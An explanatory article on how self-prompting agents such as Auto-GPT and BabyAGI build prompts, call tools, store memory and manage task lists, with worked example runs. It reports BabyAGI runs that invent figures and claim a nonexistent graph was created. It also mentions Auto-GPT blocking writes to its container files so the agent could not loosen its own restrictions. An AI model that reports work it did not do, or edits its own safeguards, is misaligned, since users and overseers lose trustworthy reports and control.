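# Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and other self-prompting agents: how they work, what they can do, and whether they run on hosted or open models

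## What is a self-prompting agent?

A self-prompting agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly, building each new prompt from the model's earlier output and the results of the actions that followed. A person supplies the initial goal, then the program writes the prompts. The design became famous in the spring of 2023 through two pieces of free software, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI. The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on March 30 of that year. BabyAGI is a much smaller program that works through a list of tasks and keeps adding to it. The coding agents of 2026, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, still use the same basic loop.

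### A single call

A language model is a program trained to continue text. Most programmers use one through an API (application programming interface), a paid service that lets their program send requests to a company's servers. The text sent to the model is called the prompt, and each request ends when the model's reply comes back.

Anthropic's *Working with messages*, a guide for programmers, gives a minimal example of a conversation. The program sends "Hello, Claude" and gets "Hello!" back. To ask a follow-up question, it has to send the greeting, the reply and the new question, because the API keeps nothing from the previous call. Some APIs can store the conversation on a server for the caller, but the model still starts from nothing each time. The guide also mentions that a programmer can make up the earlier replies in a request. A model's apparent memory of a conversation is therefore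 text that another program keeps and can edit.

Companies bill for these calls by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The ratio varies between models. Anthropic says a million tokens hold about 750,000 words on its older models and about 555,000 on Claude Opus 4.7 and later models.

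### The loop

Three additions turn the single call into an agent: a loop that calls the model again without waiting for a person, a record of the model's notes and past results that goes into every prompt, and a channel through which the model's output causes actions. In outline:

```
record = [instructions, descriptions of the tools, goal]
repeat at most 100 times:
    output = call_model(record)
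    add output to record
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user and stop
    result = run(the tool call)
    add result to record
```

A tool call is model output in a fixed format that names an action and its inputs. The scaffold is the ordinary code that does everything else in those eight lines. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes essentially this procedure as the core of OpenAI's coding agent.

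Suppose the goal is to find the opening hours of a shop, Harbour Books, and save them to a file, and the scaffold offers two tools, `search` and `write_file`. On the first pass the record holds only the instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the goal. The model returns a sentence to the effect that it needs the hours first and should search for them, and then a tool call, in the form that Anthropic uses for its Claude models:

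```
{"name": "search", "input": {"query": "Harbour Books opening hours"}}
```

So far the model has only written text. The scaffold reads it, sends the query to a search engine, and gets back a line giving the hours as Monday to Saturday, 9:30 to 18:00. It adds both the model's output and the search result to the record.

On the second pass the prompt therefore contains the goal, the plan and the hours, and the likely continuation of that text is different:

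```
{"name": "write_file", "input": {"path": "hours.txt", "text": "Mon-Sat 9:30-18:00"}}
```

The scaffold writes the file and notes this in the record. A third call to the model produces a closing sentence for the user and no tool call, so the loop stops.

The order of the steps, searching and then saving, came from the model's continuation of the record, not from a rule someone wrote. This is why the same few lines of code can handle a quite different task when the goal changes. Mistakes tend to persist for the same reason. If the search had turned up another shop of the same name, the wrong hours would have entered the record, and every later call would have started from them.

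Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settles on the definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and takes "to achieve a goal" to mean that the loop has an end. The loop in the code above ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. Nothing checks the file, so the loop can end before the goal is achieved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that finishes by writing that it has booked a flight, when success depends on whether the airline's database contains a reservation. A programmer can add a check of the result as one more tool. The cap on the number of passes keeps the loop from running forever.

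### From output to action

"The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The scaffold can therefore always refuse a tool call, or ask a person, before acting on it. The developers of AutoGPT, as the project now spells its name, write in its documentation that the user has to authorize every action, and that they hope to loosen this over time. Codex adds a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can touch. According to Bolin, though, the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex, and tools that a user plugs in from elsewhere have to provide their own protection.

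The scaffold does not have to run on the user's machine. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic runs both the action and the loop on its own servers, so one request may trigger several searches before a reply comes back. If this loop reaches its limit, the reply is marked as paused, and the user's program has to send the conversation back to continue the work.

Newer models have been trained to use tools. Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with its standard tools, such as those for shell commands and file editing, and reports that the model calls them more reliably than custom equivalents. In 2023, Auto-GPT had to spell out its format in the prompt, with no guarantee that the model would follow it.

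Engineers also call the scaffold a harness, though they don't fully agree that the two are the same. In *Demystifying evals*, Anthropic treats the words as synonyms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the instructions and tool descriptions (scaffolding) from the code that runs the loop (harness), but acknowledges that many products use "harness" for everything except the model. This distinction matters mainly to people who train models. To understand an agent, it is enough to separate the model from everything else.

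### The record

Part of the record is self-talk, which is text the model writes for its own later use, such as plans, reminders and criticism of the last step. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines it exactly. An agent has a set of possible actions *A*, such as searching or clicking. At each step *t* it picks an action based on its context *c*ₜ, the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far. *ReAct* enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all possible pieces of language. An action from *L* is called a thought. It changes nothing outside the agent and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context, so that *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought). In the bookshop example, the sentence about needing the hours first was a thought, and the search was an ordinary action. The definition leaves open whether thoughts improve the agent's choices, which is an empirical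 question.

Everything in the record costs money each time the loop sends it. If the starting prompt has *p* tokens and each pass adds *k* more, then *n* calls send *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in all, a total that grows with the square of the number of calls. With a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens, 1,000 more per pass, and 100 calls, the last prompt is only about 101,000 tokens long, but the scaffold has sent 5.15 million. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, at $8 per million input tokens, so the input alone would cost about $41.

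In practice the bill is much lower, because the provider can reuse the computation for the part of a prompt that has not changed. Anthropic charges a tenth of the usual price for this reused input, which would bring the $41 down to about $5. The saving applies only if the new prompt begins with exactly the old one. Bolin explains that, for this reason, the Codex scaffold adds a message at the end when the working directory changes, rather than correcting the earlier message. An early bug lost the saving by listing some of the tools in a different order from one request to the next.

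There is also a hard limit called the context window, which is the most tokens a model can take into account in one call, counting both the prompt and the reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and contrasts it with the much larger body of text the company trained the model on. Current Claude models have windows of a million tokens. The agent in the example above would fill one after about a thousand passes, and an agent that reads long web pages or large files would fill it far sooner.

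A scaffold can deal with a full context window in several ways. Codex, for example, compacts the conversation once it passes a certain length, replacing all of it with a shorter substitute. In an early version, this substitute was a summary that the model wrote on request. In later calls the model has only the summary, so it loses any detail the summary omits unless a tool can fetch it again.

The scaffold can also keep old material outside the prompt and bring back pieces as needed. A vector store is a database built for this. It turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Given a query, it returns the texts whose lists are closest to the query's. An agent with a stored note about Harbour Books could find it by searching for "when does the bookshop open", even though the note and the query share almost no words. The scaffold still has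 to paste the note into the prompt before it can affect the model's output.

### Where the design came from

Auto-GPT's developers date their idea to the publication of OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, but its parts were older. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained a model to use a text-only web browser through written commands (*WebGPT*, 2021). The model received a new prompt at each step, and its only memory was a running summary. Karpas, Abend and colleagues proposed a general architecture for connecting language models to outside sources of knowledge and reasoning (*MRKL Systems*, 2022). *Toolformer* (2023) dealt with models that teach themselves to use tools.

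For amateurs, the more important change was probably that the method required less training. Nakano and colleagues collected around 6,000 demonstrations, mostly on the questions they cared about, because an ordinary language model could not use their browser's commands. Yao and colleagues mostly left the model unchanged and put one to six worked examples in the prompt, which anyone with API access could do.

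### Open code and open weights

People often call agents "open source", which can refer to the scaffold or the model. The scaffold's code may be public, so that anyone can read, copy and change it. A model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training, which a company may publish for download or keep on its own servers. Strictly, a model with published weights is open-weight, since the company may not have released the data or code used to train it. An agent can combine an open scaffold with a closed model, or the reverse.

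| | Weights kept by the company | Weights open to download |
|---|---|---|
| **Public scaffold code** | Auto-GPT calling GPT-4 in 2023 | Codex CLI connected to a downloaded model such as gpt-oss |
| **Private scaffold code** | ChatGPT agent | A firm's in-house agent running on its own copy of Qwen |

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, operates a web browser on the user's behalf, and outsiders can't inspect its code or its model. The in-house agent is a made-up example, but a firm could easily set one up by downloading Qwen, a family of Chinese models, and keeping its own code private.

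Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, shows how easily an agent can switch between hosted and open models. Its code is public, and users can change the address to which it sends prompts. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), it can use any model behind the right type of interface. Hugging Face nevertheless describes Codex as tightly coupled to OpenAI's models. Both descriptions seem fair, because the code allows other models, but OpenAI wrote the instructions and tools for its own, and another model may do worse with them.

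A model in the right-hand column may run at home or on a company's servers. Many companies rent out access to open-weight models through APIs, and users who don't own the hardware often choose this option. They still depend on a supplier, but they can switch suppliers and keep the same model. GPT-4 users in 2023 could not download a copy to run elsewhere, because OpenAI had not published the weights.

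Anyone could read Auto-GPT's code, rewrite its prompt or remove the step that asked for approval. But running it in its usual form required a paid OpenAI account, and each pass through the loop sent the record to OpenAI's servers.

Even when an agent's code is public, part of its prompt can be hidden. Bolin explains that when Codex calls OpenAI's API, the server adds its own system message, which takes priority over the scaffold's instructions. The API also returns some of the model's reasoning in encrypted form. The scaffold stores this reasoning in the record and sends it back with the next request, but the person running the agent cannot read it.

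## How does Auto-GPT turn a goal into actions?

Auto-GPT adds to the basic loop a long, mostly fixed prompt and about twenty commands for the model to choose from. Its developers describe the idea in the documentation as "let an LLM decide what to do over and over". The version that made the project famous dates from April 2023. Its code is still easy to find, for instance in Abid's *AutoGPT* (2023), a copy posted on Hugging Face on April 19.

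When first started, Auto-GPT asks the user to name the agent, describe its role, and enter up to five goals. It saves the answers and offers to reuse them next time. The program supplies the rest of the first prompt.

### The prompt

In the April version, a prompt has these parts, in this order:

```
 1  name, role and general instructions
 2  goals
 3  constraints
 4  commands
 5  resources
 6  rules for self-evaluation
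 7  format for the reply
 8  current date and time
 9  entries retrieved from memory
10  recent messages and command results
11  request for the next command
```

Only parts 8 to 10 change from one call to the next. The programmers put the request last because, as they explain in a comment in the code, all the material in between can distract the model from its immediate job of picking a command.

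*AutoGPT's Prompt*, a blog post, reproduces a prompt from April 18, 2023. The agent is called Entrepreneur-GPT, and its role is to develop and run businesses. The user's three goals were to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and manage several businesses without help. The scaffold sent the role description unfinished, ending with the words "with the". After the role comes an instruction that is the same for every agent, which is to make all decisions independently and prefer simple strategies with "no legal complications".

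The prompt then lists four constraints. One is that short-term memory holds only about 4,000 words, so the model should save important information to files immediately. Another is to think about similar events as a way to remember past ones. This can help because the scaffold searches its memory with the text of the latest messages, so a reply that mentions an earlier event makes the search more likely to find the entry about it. The other two are "No user assistance" and an instruction to use only the commands on the list.

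The list gives each command a name and the inputs it needs. One prompt from that month, for an agent that writes stories, has twenty of them:

| Purpose | Commands |
|---|---|
| Web | `google`, `browse_website` |
| Files | `write_to_file`, `read_file`, `append_to_file`, `delete_file`, `search_files` |
| Code | `clone_repository`, `evaluate_code`, `improve_code`, `write_tests`, `execute_python_file` |
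| Helper agents | `start_agent`, `message_agent`, `list_agents`, `delete_agent` |
| Publishing | `generate_image`, `send_tweet` |
| Control | `do_nothing`, `task_complete` |

The available commands depended on the version and the user's settings. Entrepreneur-GPT had no command for tweeting, despite its goal about Twitter, but it did have `execute_shell`, which runs shell commands on the user's computer. The scaffold included `execute_shell` only if the user had allowed it.

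Some command names are misleading. `execute_python_file` runs a program, but `evaluate_code` only sends the code to a language model and returns the model's assessment. The developers renamed `evaluate_code` to `analyze_code` in version 0.2.2.

The section on resources lists internet access, long-term memory, helper agents that run on GPT-3.5 (OpenAI's cheaper and weaker model at the time), and file output. The section only describes these resources, and the model needs a command to use one. Long-term memory had no command because by then the scaffold handled it automatically.

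Finally, under four rules, the model should review its actions, criticize its behavior, reflect on past decisions, and finish in as few steps as possible, since "every command has a cost". The scaffold doesn't measure any of this, so the rules can affect a run only by changing what the model writes.

### The reply

The model must reply in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange labelled data. Each reply contains five pieces of self-talk and exactly one command.

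A programmer who posts as stevenic tested this by hand. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* (2023), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, stevenic tells of a night spent running the prompts through GPT-4 manually, in place of the scaffold. The agent was called Story-GPT, and its only goal was to write a short story about flowers. The first reply looked like this, in paraphrase:

| Field | What the prompt asks for | What GPT-4 wrote |
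|---|---|---|
| `text` | a thought | It needs to write a short story about flowers. |
| `reasoning` | the reasoning | The user set this task and presumably wants something original and coherent. |
| `plan` | a short bulleted long-term plan | Research flowers, think of ideas, pick one and outline it, write a draft, edit it, make a cover image, tweet the result to the user. |
| `criticism` | constructive self-criticism | It should avoid plagiarism and clichés, and not make the story too complicated. |
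| `speak` | a summary to say to the user | It will research, write and edit the story, then send it. |
| `command` | a name and its inputs | `google`, with the query "types of flowers and their meanings" |

The user hadn't asked for a cover image or a tweet. They probably got into the plan because the list of commands offered both.

A model writes its reply from beginning to end, so the order of the fields matters. When the self-talk comes first, the model writes the command as a continuation of its reasoning and plan. The project's earliest code put the command first, so the "reasoning" could only explain a command the model had already written.

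The `speak` field is for the user, and the program can read it aloud. The other fields also appear on the screen, and the program includes them in later prompts, which is how a plan carries over from one call to the next.

### From reply to action

The scaffold has to parse the model's reply before it can act on it, and models often got the format slightly wrong. According to stevenic, they sometimes added or dropped a closing brace, forgot the command, or made one up. In an early log in Auto-GPT's repository, for example, the model's plan included the step "Evaluate and select ideas", and on a later turn the model gave that phrase as the name of a command. The scaffold returned a message that no such command existed.

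Auto-GPT's code tries several repairs on a malformed reply. If they all fail, a flaw in the mid-April version leaves the previous command's name and inputs in place, so the old command comes up for approval again. Without an approval step, it runs a second time. Stevenic's rewrite of the program sent an error message back to the model instead. The model usually corrected the mistake, and stevenic reported making roughly 100 calls in a row without an error.

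Next, the program shows the user the command and its inputs, and waits for a reply. In version 0.2.2, the user could type `y` to approve one command, `y -N` to approve *N* commands in a row, or `n` to quit. The program treated any other reply as feedback, which it recorded as the command's result instead of running the command.

A person could steer the agent at every step, even though the prompt ruled out user assistance, but the model had no command for asking a question. Stevenic thought this was a mistake and added one called `ask`. When stevenic requested the number of a nearby plumber, the model used `ask` to find out where the user lived before searching. The original Auto-GPT would have had to guess the location unless the user volunteered it at the approval step.

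Continuous mode removes the approval step. The developers advised against it, warning that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". A user could set a maximum number of passes through the loop, or stop the program from the keyboard. For tasks with high security requirements, the developers recommended running the agent in a virtual machine, which isolates it from the rest of the computer.

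Later versions added more protection. According to AutoGPT's *Releases*, version 0.4.0 let users switch off whole groups of commands and block particular shell commands. Version 0.4.1 fixed the blocking code, whose logic was inverted. Version 0.4.3 stopped the agent from writing to `Dockerfile` and `docker-compose.yml`. These files define the container, an isolated environment in which many users ran Auto-GPT, so an agent that could edit them might have loosened its own restrictions.

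### The next prompt

After running a command, the scaffold turns the result into a line of text and adds it to the message history, which already holds the model's reply. It also saves the reply, the result and any feedback together in a separate memory.

To build the next prompt, the scaffold searches the memory for up to ten entries that resemble the last nine messages. It puts the entries it finds under the words "This reminds you of these events from your past". Then it adds messages from the history, newest first, until the next one would not fit.

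Each call had little room for recent history. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the mid-April code reserved 1,000 for the reply and allowed up to 2,500 for the fixed text and retrieved entries, dropping entries until they fit. That could leave only about 500 tokens for the recent history, roughly enough for the latest reply and a short result. A single long web page could push out everything before it, so the prompt's advice to save important information to files was sensible, although the model would later have to choose to read the right file.

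Stevenic also noticed that each reply seemed to enter the prompt twice, once from the memory and once from the history, which wasted space, but said another part of the program might remove the duplicates. The code that assembles the prompt doesn't remove them, and it can include the results twice as well, since they are also in both places. During the first ten steps of a run, the search can return every entry in the memory, so most of the text it returns is probably already in the history.

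Auto-GPT's developers presented it as a GPT-4 experiment, but according to a comment in the mid-April code, the main loop was hard-wired to GPT-3.5. Users could change the model in the settings. Version 0.4.4 made GPT-4 the default for choosing commands "once again". People who tried Auto-GPT that spring may therefore have seen quite different behavior, depending on their version and settings.

### A short story about flowers

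In Stevenic's flower story, for example, the first command was the web search. The result that went into the next prompt was a list of seven rose colors with their meanings, such as purity for white and jealousy for yellow, and it included no other flowers.

The second reply acknowledged the list and dropped the first item of the plan, research. It repeated the other items word for word, as one would expect from a model continuing a text that contains its own previous plan. The command was `start_agent`, which opens a separate conversation with a model. The new agent, named Idea Generator, had instructions to summarize a story in one sentence, following a pattern with a character, an action, a flower and a reason.

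The helper's prompt mentioned flowers "and their meanings", but didn't include the meanings that the search had just found. The helper received only its own instructions, so GPT-4 would have had to copy the list into them, and the format included no cue to do so. Stevenic added an input called `memory` to the command and ran the same step again. This time GPT-4 copied in all seven meanings, and the helper returned a sentence about a woman who remembers her first love in a garden of white roses, with dark crimson ones for her grief.

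Later in the run, after a second helper, Idea Evaluator, had rated eight ideas, the main model had to choose the best one. Sometimes it picked `do_nothing` at this point. In the run that stevenic published, it wrote a Python program containing all eight ideas, their ratings and the explanations for the ratings, and submitted the program to `evaluate_code`.

According to the model's self-talk, the program should choose the idea with the highest rating and "the most convincing explanation". The code treats the longest explanation as the most convincing. This tie-break made no difference here, because only one idea had a rating of 5. The program couldn't have run, since several of its strings contain apostrophes that Python would read as the end of the string. But `evaluate_code` would have sent the program to another model to predict the output, rather than running it.

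Stevenic replaced this step with a new command, `make_choice`, whose only input is the choice itself. GPT-4 chose the top-rated idea, about a botanist who discovers a rare orchid in the Amazon rainforest, and the command returned its input unchanged. `make_choice` only records a decision, but it saves a call to the model.

The published run stops there, before any of the story is written. It took at least six model calls to get that far, four by the main agent and one by each helper. GPT-4 could have written a short story about flowers in a single call.

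### Were the helpers worth it?

Stevenic decided that the helper agents were mostly unnecessary. Unlike a web search, which brings in information that the model doesn't have, a helper is another call to a language model, and in stevenic's view it makes no decision that the main model couldn't have made in its own reply. Stevenic estimated that removing the helpers from the rewrite "pretty much cut the number of model calls in half". No counts were published, but the estimate is plausible because each helper in the flower run takes two calls, one in which the main agent writes the instructions and one in which the helper follows them.

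Using helpers may still have advantages. The Auto-GPT prompt describes them as a way to delegate simple tasks to GPT-3.5, which was cheaper than GPT-4. Another participant in the thread argued that a single conversation is biased by its own earlier text, so separate prompts, which can disagree with one another, might reach better decisions. The flower run doesn't test this argument, because the main model accepted Idea Evaluator's ratings.

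Stevenic later used helpers too, for a performance of *Macbeth* in which a separate agent played each character and every agent could see the dialogue so far. The first scene worked well, except that one line went to the wrong witch. Stevenic admitted the irony and said the scenario was built specially to give agents a purpose.

The rewrite also dropped most of the other commands. Stevenic replaced a general command for running JavaScript with a narrower one for calculations, because the model had used the general one for "all sorts of oddball reasons". Even with this simpler setup, rolling a twenty-sided die took two model calls, one to generate the number and one to report it to the user. Some of this overhead comes from the loop itself, because the model can't see an action's result until the next call.

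Auto-GPT's developers removed the `send_tweet` command in version 0.4.0 because plugins (optional add-ons) now covered it. In 0.4.3 they removed `analyze_code`, `improve_code`, `write_tests` and other commands that they considered either redundant or better suited to plugins.

### Long-term memory

In the earliest version of Auto-GPT, the model managed its own long-term memory with commands to add, overwrite and delete entries. The scaffold pasted the whole list of entries into each prompt. In at least one early version of the code, the command for adding an entry could not have worked, because it was `memory_add` in the prompt and the scaffold recognized only `commit_memory`.

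The early log in the repository shows the intended behavior and a weakness of it. The model read a summary of an article about 18 online business ideas, but the summary included only five of them. The model then saved an entry that began "18 profitable online business ideas" and listed the same five. The next prompt began a new conversation and contained nothing from the article except this entry, so the other 13 ideas were lost.

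By mid-April the scaffold was automatically saving every reply and result, rather than only what the model selected. The memory was a vector store, as in BabyAGI. By default Auto-GPT kept it in a file on the user's computer, but it could also use an outside system (Pinecone, Redis, Milvus or Weaviate). Users could load documents in advance, split into overlapping chunks, and the agent would retrieve relevant passages as it worked.

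For most people, Auto-GPT's "long-term" memory lasted for only one run. The program wiped the memory each time it started, although users with Redis could turn this off. The memory was meant to bring back information from earlier in the run that no longer fitted into the prompt.

Stevenic didn't see a need for it, at least on the one task stevenic had worked through completely. The rewrite kept the replies and results in order in the conversation. Stevenic thought this also helped by showing the model a steady pattern of thinking, acting and thinking again. This works only as long as the conversation fits into the context window, so stevenic might well have reached a different conclusion on a longer task.

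Version 0.3.0 added a running summary, which the program updated after every step. A summary keeps track of the overall course of events, which a handful of similar entries may not, but it can lose details, as the entry about the 18 business ideas did.

In version 0.4.0, the developers removed Pinecone, Milvus and Weaviate because they were incompatible with work on a new memory system. They also removed Redis, but planned to restore it. AutoGPT's release notes describe keeping only the local file as a temporary measure to make development simpler and faster. A later version of AutoGPT's *Memory* page warns at the top that all four systems have been removed, but still explains how to select Pinecone or Redis.

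Most users probably lost little. Databases like Pinecone are built to search enormous collections, whereas Auto-GPT added one entry per step and usually started each run with none. A run of 100 steps would produce about 100 entries, and an ordinary computer can compare a query with all of them almost instantly.

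## How does BabyAGI run on a task list?

BabyAGI keeps its plan in a list that ordinary code maintains, and it calls a language model three times for each task it takes off the list. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, published it a few days after Auto-GPT. It is a cut-down version of a larger agent he described on March 28, 2023, in *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*, an article that GPT-4 wrote from his code. The short version has 140 lines, 105 of them code, according to Nakajima's notes to *babyagi* (2023). The name came from people's reactions to the larger agent, and Nakajima adds that he doesn't mean to imply that the program is AGI (artificial general intelligence).

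The user supplies an objective and a first task, which is often just to make a list of tasks.

### Three calls per task

Each of the program's three parts, which Nakajima calls agents, is a short function that fills in a fixed prompt and calls the model once. No conversation carries over from one call to the next.

| Call | What the prompt contains | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | the objective, the current task and, in most versions, the names of up to five finished tasks | free text, which counts as the task's result |
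| Task creation | the objective, the latest result, the task it came from, the tasks still waiting | new tasks, one per line |
| Prioritization | the objective, all waiting tasks including the new ones, the number to start from | a numbered list, which replaces the old one |

The whole program then comes down to this:

```
tasks = [first task]
repeat until tasks is empty:
    task   = take the first item off tasks
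    names  = search(store, objective, best 5)
    result = execute(objective, names, task)
    save result and task name in store
    new    = create_tasks(objective, result, task, tasks)
    tasks  = prioritize(objective, tasks + new)
```

The settings appear in waynejo's *babyagi_scala*, a close translation of BabyAGI into the programming language Scala. It sends all three calls to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4. It limits the execution reply to 2,000 tokens, the reordered list to 1,000, and the reply with new tasks to 100, which is room for perhaps seven or eight short tasks. Nakajima soon made GPT-3.5 BabyAGI's default and added an option to run the program on Meta's Llama model.

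The code does very little checking of the model's output. The prioritization prompt includes an instruction not to remove any tasks, but the code replaces the old list with whatever the model returns, so any task the model leaves out is lost. Some versions also treat any line with a full stop in it as a task, so extra text can end up in the queue. SEP's *How Autonomous AI Agents Leverage Text Completion Capabilities* reproduces a list of tasks about neural networks ending at number 19, followed by the model's note explaining why it had put number 19 last. Those versions would have added the note to the queue.

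### A weather report in three rounds

LangChain, a toolkit for building programs around language models, has its own version of BabyAGI. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* prints a run with the objective of writing a weather report for San Francisco that day. The first task was to make a to-do list, and LangChain stopped the run after three rounds. At the start of each round, the queue looked like this (with the wording shortened):

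```
Round 1    1  make a to-do list

Round 2    2  get the expected temperature range
           3  get the expected precipitation
           4  analyze the data and write the report
           5  check current conditions
           6  publish the report

Round 3    3  check current conditions
           4  calculate the average temperature
           5  find the probability of precipitation
           6  look for weather warnings
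           7  research historical patterns
           8  compare the range with the historical average
           9  get the expected precipitation
          10  analyze the data and write the report
          11  publish the report
```

In round 1 the model returned a to-do list with four items. BabyAGI passed this list to the task creation call as a result, instead of adding its items directly to the queue. That call generated five new tasks, and the prioritization call put them in order.

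In round 2 the execution call returned a temperature range, and the creation call added five more tasks, mostly about temperature and history. One of them, the probability of precipitation, overlaps with a task already on the list, although the prompt forbids overlap. The prioritization call moved the check of current conditions to the front and put most of the new tasks ahead of the report. The number of tasks to complete before writing the report rose from two at the start of round 2 to seven a round later.

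### Why the list rarely runs out

If *L*ₜ is the length of the list at the start of round *t*, and the round adds *m*ₜ new tasks, then

*L*ₜ₊₁ = *L*ₜ − 1 + *m*ₜ

Each round of the weather run finished one task and added five, so the list grew from 1 to 5 to 9. At that rate, after 100 rounds the program would have finished 100 tasks and have 401 waiting. The list can reach zero only if rounds add fewer than one new task on average. GPT-4's article about the larger agent had already listed this risk, describing it as an overload that occurs when "the task generation rate exceeds the completion rate".

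BabyAGI's design makes it unlikely that each result will add fewer than one new task on average. The creation prompt instructs the model to create new tasks after every result, without telling it that there might be none to add. LangChain's code turns every non-blank line of the reply into a task, so if the model answered that the objective was complete, the code would add that sentence to the list. This leaves prioritization as the only step that can shorten the list, which happens if the model drops tasks it was told to keep.

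The *BabyAGI* page in LangChain's JavaScript documentation shows a run of ten rounds in which the task list had 1, 8, 12, 12, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8 and 6 entries. Several of the lists break off in the middle of their last task, probably because the model's reply had reached its maximum length, and any tasks after that point were lost. The length limit therefore restricted the list's growth, but only crudely, by cutting off whatever came last. In another run on the same page, the task of writing the report was last on the list, so a cut like this would have removed it first.

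The ten-round run also shows that the program can't detect when it has met its objective, which in this case was a short weather report for San Francisco. The first task met this objective by reporting that the day was sunny and 70 degrees Fahrenheit, with light winds and low humidity. No step compares the results with the objective, so the program went on to research average wind speeds and plan graphs until it reached the limit LangChain had set. Nakajima's own script had no such limit, and he warned users that leaving it running could lead to heavy API usage.

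### How BabyAGI stores and recalls results

After each task, the program sends the result to a separate OpenAI model that turns it into an embedding, the list of numbers by which a vector store compares texts. It saves the embedding in Pinecone, a commercial vector store, together with the result and the name of the task. An early edition of LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* sets the length of each embedding at 1,536 numbers and the measure of closeness as cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, this is

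cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the objective of writing a weather report were (3, 4) and a stored result about temperatures were (4, 3). Both have length 5, so their similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A stored list of websites that publish weather reports, at (0, 5), scores 20/25 = 0.80. The search returns the highest-scoring entries, so the temperatures come first.

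One might expect the program to search with the current task, but it searches with the objective. The difference can matter. If the current task is to publish the report, and its embedding is (−3, 4), the ranking turns around:

| Stored result | Similarity to the objective (3, 4) | Similarity to the current task (−3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Websites (0, 5) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

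The objective stays the same throughout a run, so each result's score does too. Once the store holds five results that closely resemble the objective, the search will keep returning those five for every task until a new result scores higher than one of them.

The search also returns only the names of the tasks, not their results. Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, an overview for IBM, write that the program can use the results of the first task to inform the second. In the code, this happens only indirectly. The creation call receives the latest result, and whatever it puts into the name of a new task can reach a later execution call. The rest of the result stays in the store. In waynejo's translation, the program runs the search but leaves even the names out of the prompt. According to Nakajima's notes, the execution prompt contains only the objective, the task and a description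 of the system's job, so his first script probably left the names out too.

The three-round weather run shows this effect. The model gave the day's temperature range as 55 to 68 degrees in round 2 and 60 to 70 in round 3. The round 3 prompt could list a task about the temperature range as finished, but could not include its answer.

BabyAGI can also repeat a task it has already finished, because the creation prompt lists only the tasks still waiting and the one just completed. In round 5 of LangChain's ten-round run, the program looked up San Francisco's average wind speed over the past month and got 3.2 meters per second. It did the same task again in round 10 and got 2.7.

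Memory could also carry over from one run to another. The early edition of LangChain's guide includes a run about interstellar travel, with "brush my teeth" as a joke first task. By the third round, the model referred to completed work on extreme gravitational forces and survival in extreme environments, though the run had covered neither. The program reuses an existing Pinecone database if it finds one, so these were probably the names of tasks from an earlier run. Auto-GPT avoided this by wiping its memory at each start.

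### Doing a task without tools

The short script had no tools, so it could only write about a task. Its execution call returned text, which the program stored as the result. LangChain's guide describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks", and the JavaScript documentation explains that its first example gives no concrete results because the agent has no tools.

Without tools, the model sometimes produced only a promise to do the task. When asked to check the temperature in San Francisco, it replied that it would use an online weather service. In other cases it made up an answer, such as the two temperature ranges or, in the next round of the same run, a UV index of 5. The creation call treats both kinds of text as finished work, but the invented answers are more harmful because they are harder for a reader to recognize.

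In LangChain's ten-round run, a small agent that could search the web replaced the execution call. Each pass through the main loop could therefore include several searches before the agent returned a result. Some answers became specific, such as a forecast of 63, 65, 71, 73 and 66 degrees for the coming days. But the agent had no tool for drawing, so when the queue reached a task to create a graph, it returned a one-line description of the graph. The next round's output included the claim that the forecast "can be seen in the graph created", although no graph existed.

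### An explicit queue or a plan in the text

BabyAGI keeps its plan as a list in the program's memory, and the code always takes the first item. In Auto-GPT, the plan is a few lines of text that the model rewrites in every reply, and the model chooses each action. BabyAGI revises its list after every task, so Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* oversimplifies slightly when it says that BabyAGI plans a whole sequence at once while Auto-GPT plans each step individually.

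A person can read, count or edit the tasks in an explicit queue. The queue doesn't depend on old messages staying in the context window, and the execution prompt stays short because it includes no history. However, BabyAGI makes three model calls for every task, even when the result gives no reason to change the plan. The execution prompt also omits the rest of the plan, and the prompt for ordering tasks doesn't include the results. Auto-GPT puts the goal, the recent results and the plan in the same prompt, as far as they fit.

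The larger practical difference in 2023 was that Auto-GPT had tools. A better queue would not have given BabyAGI the weather.

### Later versions

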